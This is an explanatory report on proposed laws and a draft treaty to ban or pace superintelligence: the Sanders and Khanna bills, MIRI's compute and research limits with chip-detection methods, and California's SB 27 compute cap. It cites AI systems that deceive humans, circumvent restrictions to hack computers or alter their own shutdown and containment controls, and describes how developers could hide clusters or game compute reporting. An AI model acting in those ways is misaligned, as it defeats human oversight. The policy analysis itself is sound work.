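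Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump opposes such controls. He told the United Nations that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" made it sound fake. His use of the term does not affect the bill, which has its own definition, but it may confuse voters about what Sanders wants to ban.

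Not all researchers share the doubts about regulation. Several employees of AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

### Khanna's bill and the British bill

Khanna gave the broadcaster CNBC a summary of the Human Control Over AI Act in late September, before introducing the bill. As *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes the summary, the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve. It would also ban models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency had approved the activity.

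Some of these prohibitions would be much easier for an inspector to apply than others. Shutdown controls are ordinary software, and an inspector can check a log to see whether a model altered them. Nobody can yet determine a model's core objectives from its billions of parameters, so it would be hard to prove that those objectives had changed. Recursive self-improvement is even harder to identify.

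The bill's offences for employees are much more concrete. Staff would face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, or for knowingly deploying an unauthorised system. A prosecutor could prove that someone had disabled logging without showing how dangerous the model was. These offences resemble the rules of a hazardous workplace. Khanna based the bill on conversations with AI safety organisations, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

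| | Sanders and Casar | Khanna |
|---|---|---|
| Target | AI that humans cannot control | AI that improves itself or removes human control |
| Trigger | Superintelligence; a listed warning sign; training with 10^25 operations | Recursive self-improvement; a model changing its own objectives or controls |
| Detection | Plans filed in advance; monitoring by the department | Independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory |
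| Enforcer | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | A new agency that licenses training and deployment |
| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" for companies | Criminal penalties for staff |
| Effect | None: introduced in September 2026, not law | None: announced in September 2026, not law |

Khanna's detection plan is the stronger of the two. Its auditors would report directly to the agency and could watch how a company used a model internally. The Sanders bill would have the department monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, but its sponsors do not explain how in their summary.

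In Britain, supporters have presented the ban as a matter of sovereignty. Out-Law News, published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes a speech that compared superintelligence developed in the country to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". ControlAI, which campaigns for such bans, says it is working with legislators in other countries to introduce similar ones. This partly answers the objection that the work would move abroad, because each country that joins leaves developers with one fewer destination. But the countries would need to define superintelligence in much the same way, or a laboratory could move to wherever the definition was narrowest.

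### Whether the Sanders bill bans AI already on sale

The Sanders bill would also ban systems that are not yet superintelligent but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". In November 2026, Del Schlangen argued in the libertarian magazine Reason that this clause would make today's leading AI illegal.

The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. One is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The bill bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of these traits. Deployment includes use inside a company.

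Schlangen's best evidence is the sponsors' September press release, in which they wrote that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list, so by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw systems that frontier laboratories have already built.

Lawyers could dispute whether "greatly" covers a doubling in speed. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. But as Schlangen notes, "greatly" does not qualify "automate", so a system that automates research would be illegal even if the research went no faster.

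When introducing the bill, Casar had said that it would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. This is true of the pause, which applies only above 10^25 operations, but it doesn't answer the objection to the precursor clause. That clause applies to systems with certain traits, such as deceiving humans, and as reported it sets no minimum size, so it could cover a small program that bluffs at poker.

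The sponsors might reply that they intend to ban some current models. Casar has said that AI models are already too powerful for anyone to control properly, and that Congress should ban such systems immediately. On that view, the bill is drafted soundly and Schlangen simply dislikes the policy. But then the rest of the bill makes little sense, because if most frontier models are permanently illegal because of their traits, the department has little left to charter.

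One way to reconcile the two parts is to remove the forbidden traits. According to the sponsors' summary, the agency would supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities", so a company might train a model not to help with weapons and then apply for a charter. This could work for knowledge of pathogens, which few customers need. It would be much harder for AI research, because a model that writes and debugs software well can also write and debug the software that trains models.

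The clause would cover a model already on sale, and the company that made it would be in breach by possessing it. So would anyone who had downloaded a model with published weights, and perhaps a hospital that ran one on its own machines to summarise patient notes. This would apply even if they did no AI research, because the offence depends on what the system can do. Legislators could exempt existing models by date, but the sponsors describe those models as out of control.

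Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, a person is reckless who knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway. This part of the bill is easier to defend, because requiring intent would excuse almost everyone who built a dangerous system by accident. A recklessness standard would cover a manager who saw alarming test results and carried on. But combining that standard with a vague list is a problem, because people cannot weigh the risk of breaking a rule without knowing what it covers.

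### What counts as self-improvement

In November 2026 Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" on this should be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican support. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the Sanders bill. Reason magazine found that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

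In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), Ben Lorica asks what such a ban would prohibit. Lorica, who writes about the AI industry, thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely and prefers to apply existing laws to particular uses. Lorica distinguishes a bounded improvement from an improvement to the process that generates further improvements, and asks whether using a coding agent on a training pipeline would count. The same question arises for an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results.

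A training pipeline is the software that prepares data, feeds it to the chips and updates the model. Suppose a company's coding agent rewrites part of it so that training finishes 10% sooner, and an engineer approves the change. Lorica's distinction does not settle how to classify this case. It looks bounded because the agent made one change with one gain, but the company will use the faster pipeline to train all its later models, including the next coding agent. The agent has therefore improved the process that generates further improvements.

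The scope of Khanna's ban depends on what "self" means. The coding agent did not change itself. If the next model counts as a different system, the ban doesn't cover AI systems that help to build their successors, which is the most likely route to rapid progress. If it counts as the same system, any laboratory whose agents work on its training code is probably breaking the law. The Sanders bill avoids this question by referring to a capacity to accelerate research. A gain of 10% is probably not great acceleration, but a prosecutor could ask how much the agent would achieve if the company let it rewrite everything.

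An agent that runs experiments comes closer to what the sponsors fear. It might propose two hundred changes to a small model, train a version with each and keep the best. Researchers used to do that work, so the agent has automated it in the ordinary sense. But simple programs have long done something similar, such as trying a hundred values for the size of each training step and keeping the one that works best. A ban on automating any part of research would cover those programs, while a ban on automating all of it would permit a laboratory where agents did the research and one employee approved their decisions once a day.

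Drafters could avoid some of these problems by forbidding a specific act. A law might prohibit AI systems from starting a training run above a stated size unless a named employee has reviewed and approved the plan. An auditor could check the approvals against the data centre's logs, and the rule would not restrict hospitals or students. However, the employee might approve every plan without reading it, and research could still accelerate enormously even with a person approving each run. The rule would prevent a fully automatic cycle of improvement, but Casar wants to prevent more than that.

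Lorica considers it more practical to require laboratories to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop its successor. The rule would then apply when a company decides to use the model for research, rather than when an improvement occurs, and the company can at least record that decision. Someone would still have to set the criteria, and Lorica doubts that a laboratory's own assessment would be enough. Lorica is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a model may do internal research. The public cannot use the company's research tools and training systems, so months of ordinary use might not reveal what the model would do with them.

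### Intent, deterrence and outcomes

Some advocates of a ban think the demand for exact definitions is excessive. TsviBT, who writes on the forum LessWrong, argued in 2024 that courts already judge intent in criminal cases. They cannot measure it directly, so they rely on messages, purchases and witnesses. They could use the same kinds of evidence to decide whether a group was trying to build a forbidden kind of AI.

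This would work quite well against companies that announce such an aim to investors and recruits. It would be less effective once the law was in force, because a company could describe the same training run as work on a better coding assistant, and its staff might sincerely believe it. Murder is also a misleading comparison, because a killing leaves physical evidence, and intent then helps determine how serious the crime was. In AI research, intent would have to distinguish a crime from lawful work that looks identical.

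The law of attempt and conspiracy is a closer precedent. Buying fertiliser is legal, but buying it for a bomb is part of a crime, and prosecutors often prove the purpose from what the plotters told each other. Large AI projects produce a lot of internal discussion, so a law based on intent could catch a company that set out to evade a ban. It would not catch a company that built a dangerous system without meaning to, which many supporters of these bills consider the more likely danger.

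TsviBT's stronger argument is that a ban would deter researchers even if some people could evade it. A frontier model needs many specialists as well as investors and data centres, and most of these people have comfortable legal alternatives. Few would risk twenty years in prison for work they would have to hide from future employers. The project would also lose the open recruitment and published results that speed up research. Deterrence would do little to stop a foreign government, or a small group whose method needed few resources.

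A vague ban also deters work that nobody wanted to stop. Researchers who study whether models deceive people need models that deceive, and the Sanders bill as reported would forbid them to possess such a model or fund its development. Cautious universities might abandon this research well before any prosecutor investigated. Exempting licensed safety work would reduce the problem, but a company might then describe much of its ordinary research as safety work.

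A lawyer who joined the debate in 2025 made the opposite complaint, that a ban defined by its catastrophic outcome comes too late. If the law prohibits AI that takes control from humanity, a breach is certain only after AI has taken control, when there may be no court left to hear the case. The lawyer asked instead for measurable precursors, which would let officials act early, and for strict liability, which does not require proof that the defendant intended the breach or was careless.

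The objection is decisive against one of Khanna's proposals, which would make it a crime against humanity to deploy a model that destroys civilian populations. Prosecutors could use that law only after the deaths. The objection is weaker against the Sanders bill, which bans the capacity to cause a catastrophe and adds a list of precursors. But those precursors need to be measurable, and some are hard to measure. Nuclear rules can refer to kilograms of fissile material, while deception has no agreed unit. Help with weapons is more promising, because an agency could give a model a fixed series of technical problems and specify a failing score.

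Ball and Ramakrishnan worried that companies would have an incentive to avoid looking for danger. Strict liability would weaken that incentive, because a company that is liable whether or not it knew about a dangerous trait has a reason to test early and remove the trait before anyone else finds it. That reason disappears if the company is already liable when it runs the test, since the result would be evidence against it. A workable law would have to protect companies that promptly reported a problem and stopped using the model.

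Strict liability is poorly suited to crimes punished by prison. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed a conviction for possessing an unregistered machine gun, an offence that carried up to ten years, because the jury had not needed to find that the owner knew the rifle could fire automatically. A developer might similarly not know that its model can hack, and the Sanders bill provides for twice the sentence. Congress can remove the requirement of knowledge if it says so clearly, but it seldom does that for serious crimes. Strict liability is easier to justify when the penalty falls on the company. A company could lose its charter for possessing a forbidden system, while prosecutors reserved prison for employees who knew about it or ignored the warnings.

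## A draft treaty that lists forbidden research

The Sanders bill bans AI systems for what they might be able to do, which is hard to establish before anyone has built them. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, focuses on the computing power and research that developers need to build such systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles, with the reasoning and precedents for them. The draft is probably the most detailed attempt so far to put a ban on AI research into legal language.

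MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* includes the warning "We are not policy experts". MIRI published an earlier version because people, including members of Congress, kept asking it for concrete proposals. The institute also takes a side in the debate. Two of its leading figures argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would wipe out humanity, and the drafters want a halt that could last decades.

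The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which is as hard to test as the similar wording in the Sanders bill. But much less depends on the definition here, because under Article II anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would have to prove only that a training run was too large, not what the developers intended or what the model could do.

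### Limits on training

The draft treaty would let anyone train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation before starting. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only techniques on an official list. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, except for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

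A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. People have downloaded many of these models, so a treaty could not stop anyone from using them, but it could forbid large improvements.

The treaty's main limit, 10^24 FLOP, is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had made 50 to 100 models above the limit. The pause in the Sanders bill starts ten times higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four treaty proposals that name a threshold, two of which would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP. Proposals with much the same purpose differ by a factor of a thousand because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure partly to allow for better algorithms, and they call their numbers guesses.

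A new Coalition Technical Body would run the system. An Executive Council would sit above it, with only the United States and China as members at first, each with a veto.

### Why sixteen chips

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only if they know where the chips are. The draft therefore requires owners to keep any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

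The number is based on the speed of an H100, which can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. It can perform about twice as many at 8-bit precision, but the drafters assume that a developer achieves only half the theoretical speed, which brings the figure back to about 989 trillion.

- Speed of 16 chips: 16 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second
- Time to reach 10^22 FLOP: about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
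- Time to reach 10^24 FLOP: about 63.2 million seconds, or two years

Someone with 16 undeclared chips could thus reach the monitored range in a week but would need two years to reach the banned range. These times assume that training methods don't improve. The drafters rely on an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a violator who waited a year for better methods could train an equally capable model on the same chips in eight months instead of two years, and one who waited two years could do it in less than three months.

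The limit has already changed once. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk given three months before the draft appeared, put it at eight H100s, and the drafters say it may have to return to that number.

The definition would also cover some people who have nothing to do with AI. It counts graphics chips as AI chips and limits both their speed and their combined memory, which may not exceed 1,280 gigabytes. An internet café with 100 gaming computers, each with a 16-gigabyte graphics card, has 1,600 gigabytes in one building. On a literal reading, the café would have to move its graphics cards into a monitored data centre. The draft treaty leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex, which could exempt the café.

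### Finding the chips

New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures almost all the advanced processors, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines it needs. Scher guessed in the talk that about three factories produce the key component. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, the treaty would halt AI chip production there.

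Chips that companies and governments already own are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group sympathetic to such treaties, examined the size at which detection fails. The table compares their findings with the draft's timetable.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Date by which authorities should register it | What outsiders could see |
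|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | A huge building with its own power lines |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Cooling equipment unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Nothing distinctive |

The registration dates roughly match the time a cluster of each size would need to finish a prohibited run. But they conflict with Article V, which gives countries 120 days to gather every cluster above the limit, while the appendix's estimate for the smallest ones is two years.

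Satellite images work well for finding data centres with at least about 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searches these images. In its test, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s draw, and missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records also become less useful below that size, since millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a cluster of 100 chips.

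These results assume that nobody is hiding anything. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think they could trace many of the rest, but that around a million would still be missing. They therefore cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A hidden cluster of 10,000 could complete a forbidden training run in little more than a day, which makes existing stocks a serious weakness in the treaty. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public analysis, though, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

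### What nuclear inspectors can count

The chip rules borrow heavily from nuclear safeguards, the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. The agency sets the amount of missing material that would matter at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly the amounts from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. Inspectors compare a country's records with what they measure on site and look for a shortfall.

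Nuclear inspectors also use cameras and seals so that they don't have to be present all the time. According to figures collected by Scher and colleagues, the agency monitors more than 700 facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Inspectors could count and seal AI chips in much the same way, with 16 H100s as the threshold instead of 8 kilograms of nuclear material.

The number of chips needed to train a given AI model falls by two thirds every year as training methods improve, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays the same. The IAEA has used its quantities for decades, but a limit on chips would need constant revision unless someone stopped the improvement in training methods. The treaty's chip rules therefore depend on a second set of rules that restrict research into those methods. Nuclear safeguards offer no good equivalent, because a training method is not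 a physical material and its inventor can email it abroad.

In the talk, Scher mentioned other differences. Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies develop most AI, and the same improvements can make AI both more useful and more dangerous. Unlike a nuclear weapon, a superintelligence that nobody can control would also threaten the country that built it, which favours the treaty. But Scher acknowledged that not everyone sees AI as dangerous yet.

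### Four kinds of restricted research

Article VIII restricts the following work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation it needs
- ways of spreading training across many places that would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or methods designed to evade the training limits
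- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The treaty keeps research on particular applications legal and encourages it, as long as the research does not advance general capabilities. Its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

The draft treaty would divide restricted research into two categories, controlled and prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research if they let officials monitor and review it. Countries would have to stop prohibited research, and nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The draft leaves it to a Research Controls division within the technical body to decide which projects belong in each category, answer researchers' questions and change the categories as the field develops.

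The two items on chips are the clearest. A company knows whether it is designing a more efficient AI chip, although the wording might also cover a chip that runs a small noise filter in a hearing aid. The first item is much vaguer, because the draft gives no figure for "significantly" or "dramatically". The commentary says the prohibition would have to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". That would include a large share of ordinary machine learning papers, many of which report savings of a few per cent.

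### Three borderline projects

Suppose a hospital team invents a training method that lets a model learn to recognise tumours from 500 scans instead of 50,000. Medical diagnosis is on the list of permitted applications, but a method that works on scans may also work on text, and then it could make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train. The team could find out by training a small language model with it, but that experiment might itself be restricted. If the team asked the Research Controls division for a ruling, officials would have to guess. They would probably be cautious, because the drafters worry about this kind of discovery. The drafters point out that AI still needs far more data than people do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

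In another case, ten hospitals want to train a shared model without pooling their patients' records. Each hospital trains on its own computers and sends the others occasional updates. A researcher then finds a way to do this with a hundredth of the usual traffic. One paragraph of Article VIII permits the project because it does not advance general capabilities, but another restricts it if the method would allow dangerous training outside monitored facilities. The method would be very useful to someone training a model across fifty hidden clusters of 15 chips. The draft does not say which paragraph prevails. The division could classify the project as controlled, which would let the hospitals go ahead but require them to open their work to officials.

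The third project is real. In 2017 researchers at Google published the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. They were working on machine translation and trained their models on one machine with eight graphics chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the experiments in the paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 1/250 of the treaty's reporting threshold. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the Transformer cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. An official who judged the project by its purpose would have seen a better translation tool.

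The outcome in all three cases depends on whether officials judge research by its purpose or by its effects. Purpose is easier to establish, but a test based on purpose would have allowed the Transformer. To judge research by its effects, officials would have to predict what a method will do when other people use it, which its inventors often cannot do. If officials restricted everything that might turn out to matter, the exemption for applications would be much narrower in practice than its wording suggests.

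Allowing officials to redraw the categories helps prevent the rules from becoming outdated like the American supercomputer limits, which stayed in force long after they had stopped making sense. It also makes the law less predictable. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the boundaries of restricted research immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. A project could therefore be legal on 1 March, illegal on 2 March and legal again in April. This would be tolerable if the worst consequence were an order to stop, but the draft leaves the penalties to each country, and some might unfairly imprison researchers for missing an announcement.

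### Checking on researchers

Barnett examined 36 improvements that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had adopted in pretraining, the long first stage of training a model. About half would have been possible on eight H100s or fewer, and the treaty would let anyone keep twice that many without monitoring. Nine took almost no computation to test, though some of those needed many chips for a short time.

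The estimates come from published experiments, so they leave out failed attempts and most of the work at companies that keep their methods secret. They also describe past research, and the hardware behind a typical innovation has roughly doubled each year. On that trend, it would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Research on that scale would be easier to find, but researchers trying to stay hidden would use their chips more sparingly. Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress much.

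Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, accepts that clusters of this size are "effectively undetectable" and looks for other ways to check on research. The paper lists 28 mechanisms in four groups:

- Eight are meant to uncover or deter secret projects. They include rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and international search warrants.
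- Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as today's leading AI companies. Auditors could work on site, for example, and software could check code for forbidden methods.
- Five concern declared chips. Inspectors could review training runs for new techniques, or monitor whether people were using AI models to do forbidden research.
- Three aim to stop the development or spread of AI that can do AI research, and of the algorithms and data behind it.

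Scher acknowledges that five of the 28 items on the list do not count as verification in the usual sense, and that some of the others would first need significant research and development. The list also includes polygraphs, although scientists have not established that they work for screening. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective at finding secret projects, and automated checks to work best in declared organisations.

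The most persuasive idea in the paper is to look for the results of secret research. Many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually want to test its ideas on thousands of chips. If all large clusters were monitored, inspectors could notice a technique not on the approved list and ask where it came from. This would not work against a government with its own large hidden data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

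Inspectors could also track people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred of them may be critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher thinks it is reasonable to estimate that tens of thousands of people matter. Intelligence agencies could plausibly track that many, but not every programmer who might have a good idea.

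A ban would also discourage most researchers from trying. Scher guesses that the effort spent on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If a tenth of the effort remained and progress slowed in proportion, the threefold gain in efficiency that now takes a year would take ten, and the chip limit could last for a long time. But the people who carried on might include a well-funded government team with some of the best researchers, which could progress much faster than its share of the effort suggests.

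| | Limits on training | Limits on research |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Superintelligence | Methods and chips that would make superintelligence easier to build or hide |
| Trigger | A run above 10^22 or 10^24 FLOP; more than 16 H100-equivalents | A ruling that the work belongs to one of four categories |
| Detection | Chip registers, cameras, satellites, inspectors on site | Whistleblowers, interviews, auditors, review of code |
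| Enforcer | National governments and the Coalition Technical Body | A national agency in each country, guided by the Research Controls division |
| Effect | None: a draft | None: a draft |

### Costs and enforcement

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the treaty's drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI systems, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could expose commercial and military secrets, and companies and financial markets would lose money. The drafters also write that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they defend it as necessary because progress in algorithms would otherwise cancel out the limits on computing power.

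They acknowledge that governments could abuse the powers to monitor training and track researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave a handful of people in control of a superintelligence. That may be right, but it depends on superintelligence being achievable fairly soon. Someone who doubts this would see a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection from a danger that might not arise. Scher warns that officials could use some of the 28 mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, but says that one of them, protection for whistleblowers, carries little risk.

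The United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory, which weakens enforcement between the two main powers. A country that suspected a secret project could request an inspection, and the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve every such inspection by consensus, and these two countries are its first members. If one blocked an inspection, the other would have to rely on its spies or treat the refusal as a sign of guilt.

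For countries that break the rules or refuse to join, the draft provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres. Members would agree not to regard a proportionate strike as an act of aggression. A country outside the treaty would have made no such promise and might well retaliate.

Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals from the wider group to which this one belongs, and found that they cover the monitoring of known facilities more fully than the search for hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as a breach comes to require less computing power. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, and they note that legal, commercial or diplomatic obstacles could stop a treaty sooner.

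Delay makes the plan harder to carry out. When Scher and colleagues wrote it, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance AI research by themselves, so inspectors could concentrate on training and let companies run their existing models. That assumption now looks out of date, since METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI in research. Inspectors would also have to check what the models were working on. Counting researchers would become less useful, because a secret project could replace its scientists with copies of a model, leaving inspectors with only the chips to find.

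## California's proposed cap on computing power for AI research

California's Senate Bill 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit how much of their computing power companies may spend on research and how soon they may use a new model to do it. Companies would still choose their own research methods, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would require officials to decide which methods are too dangerous to study. State Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on 7 December 2026. Its sponsors are the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project.

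The bill grew out of proposals to "pace the frontier", which means slowing AI development without necessarily stopping it. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on the tools this would need. A week later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested both of the limits now in the bill. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has advised the Secure AI Project on SB 27. Their analysis of the bill therefore comes from supporters, though it lists many faults.

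Becker's case for the cap rests on competition between the companies. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said at the press conference that developers skip basic safety practices because none of them will risk falling behind (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). A legal limit would slow the main competitors at the same time.

### The two limits

SB 27 applies to a "very large frontier developer", which according to Lifland and colleagues is a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting computing power and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The spending test resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker expects the bill to cover the five fastest-moving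 laboratories but did not name them.

The cap would limit the share of the company's computing power that could be used for frontier research. Training runs, experiments and AI agents that do research would all count towards it.

The waiting period would apply to any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and would start from the last change to the model's weights. During that time, the company could train the model further (which would restart the waiting period), evaluate it, offer it to customers or use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to "materially improve" how it designs or trains frontier models.

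Both limits would start on 1 April 2027. An ordinary California statute takes effect the following January, so legislators would have to pass this one as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

From July 2027 the California Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes, could limit the rate of AI progress in other ways or require a minimum share of computing power for safety. The office would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter, Focal News reports. Before acting, it would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Those steps would protect companies from arbitrary orders but could also make it hard to change the cap or the waiting period every quarter.

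| | What SB 27 specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The speed of frontier AI research | How much slower it should be |
| Trigger | $1 billion a year on frontier research and a model above 10^25 FLOP | The maximum share; the length of the wait |
| Detection | Monthly reports by the companies, with independent verification from October 2028 | How to count computing power; the cost of verification |
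| Enforcer | The attorney general, with limits adjusted by the Office of Emergency Services | The percentage of revenue that sets the largest fines |
| Effect | None: introduced in December 2026, not law | Supporters hope for a delay of about a year at best |

The attorney general could ask a court to order a company to comply, and could seek fines. The maximum for each violation would be $1 million a day or a percentage of the company's global annual revenue, whichever is greater. The bill leaves the percentage blank, but at 0.1%, a company with revenue of $50 billion could face a fine of $50 million a day. The bill has no criminal penalties, unlike the federal bans that Sanders and Khanna proposed.

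### What a 40% cap would do

Suppose the state sets the cap at 40%. A developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 60 of them for research. It must cut research to 40 units and can use the other 20 for customers or safety work. If its total later doubles to 200 units, it may use 80 for research, more than the 60 it used before the law.

A cap set as a share therefore delays the growth of research without slowing it. If the developer's computing power doubles every year, research returns to 60 units after about seven months, when the total reaches 150. After that, the developer stays about seven months behind where it would have been without the cap, or falls further behind if it would otherwise have raised its research share. To hold research at 40 units after the total had doubled, the state would have to lower the cap to 20%.

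The cap also makes growth in research more expensive. For every 40 units of computing power a developer adds for research, it has to find another use for 60. Customers might benefit, because a company with spare capacity has a reason to cut prices or offer more. But a company that can afford huge data centres can do more research than a smaller rival under the same percentage, so the rule rewards building more of them. In *RTFB*, a guide to the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the pseudonymous commentator Roon worried about this type of cap but supported other provisions.

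Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a much lower cap of 15%. Their sample company uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, by about a year. They expect that delay to be too short to prevent a disaster by itself, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. If computing power doubles every year, a cut from 64% to 15% would set research computing power back about two years. Their estimated delay is shorter, presumably because a company would keep its staff, its existing models and everything it had already learned.

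The cap does not require companies to spend the computing power it frees on safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how a laboratory divides its computing power, casts some doubt on whether research is the right place to cut. In one version of the model, catastrophe has a 75% probability if development runs at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers that to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by less than one further percentage point. If Gan is right, the power to set a minimum share for safety would provide most of the benefit, and the cap would add little.

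However, Gan's regulator must meet a deadline for every new capability and stay within a limit on the services customers lose, which rules out long delays from the start. Someone who thinks society needs several more years before the most capable systems arrive would reject the deadlines, and so could not use the result to judge whether a cap is worthwhile.

### Counting computing power

Capping research's share of computing power requires measuring both the computing power used for research and the total. SB 27 counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them, which Lifland and colleagues consider unfair and open to manipulation. A developer could choose the method and assign its chips to different jobs to make its reported research share as small as possible.

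For example, a company might own 100 chips that are equally fast at 16-bit precision, but the 50 newer ones can run twice as fast at 8-bit precision. It does research on the older chips and serves customers on the newer ones. Measured at 16-bit precision, research takes 50% of its computing power. If the company instead counts every chip at its fastest speed, the older chips supply 50 units out of 150, so research takes only 33%. Changing the measurement would bring the company under a 40% cap without any change to its work.

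The full web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job in chip-hours, recording the user, model, data and type of chip. Auditors would check the log, and the company would publish the totals. Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic method, but that additional measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 40% might be using 46%. An error of that size would matter more under a 15% cap.

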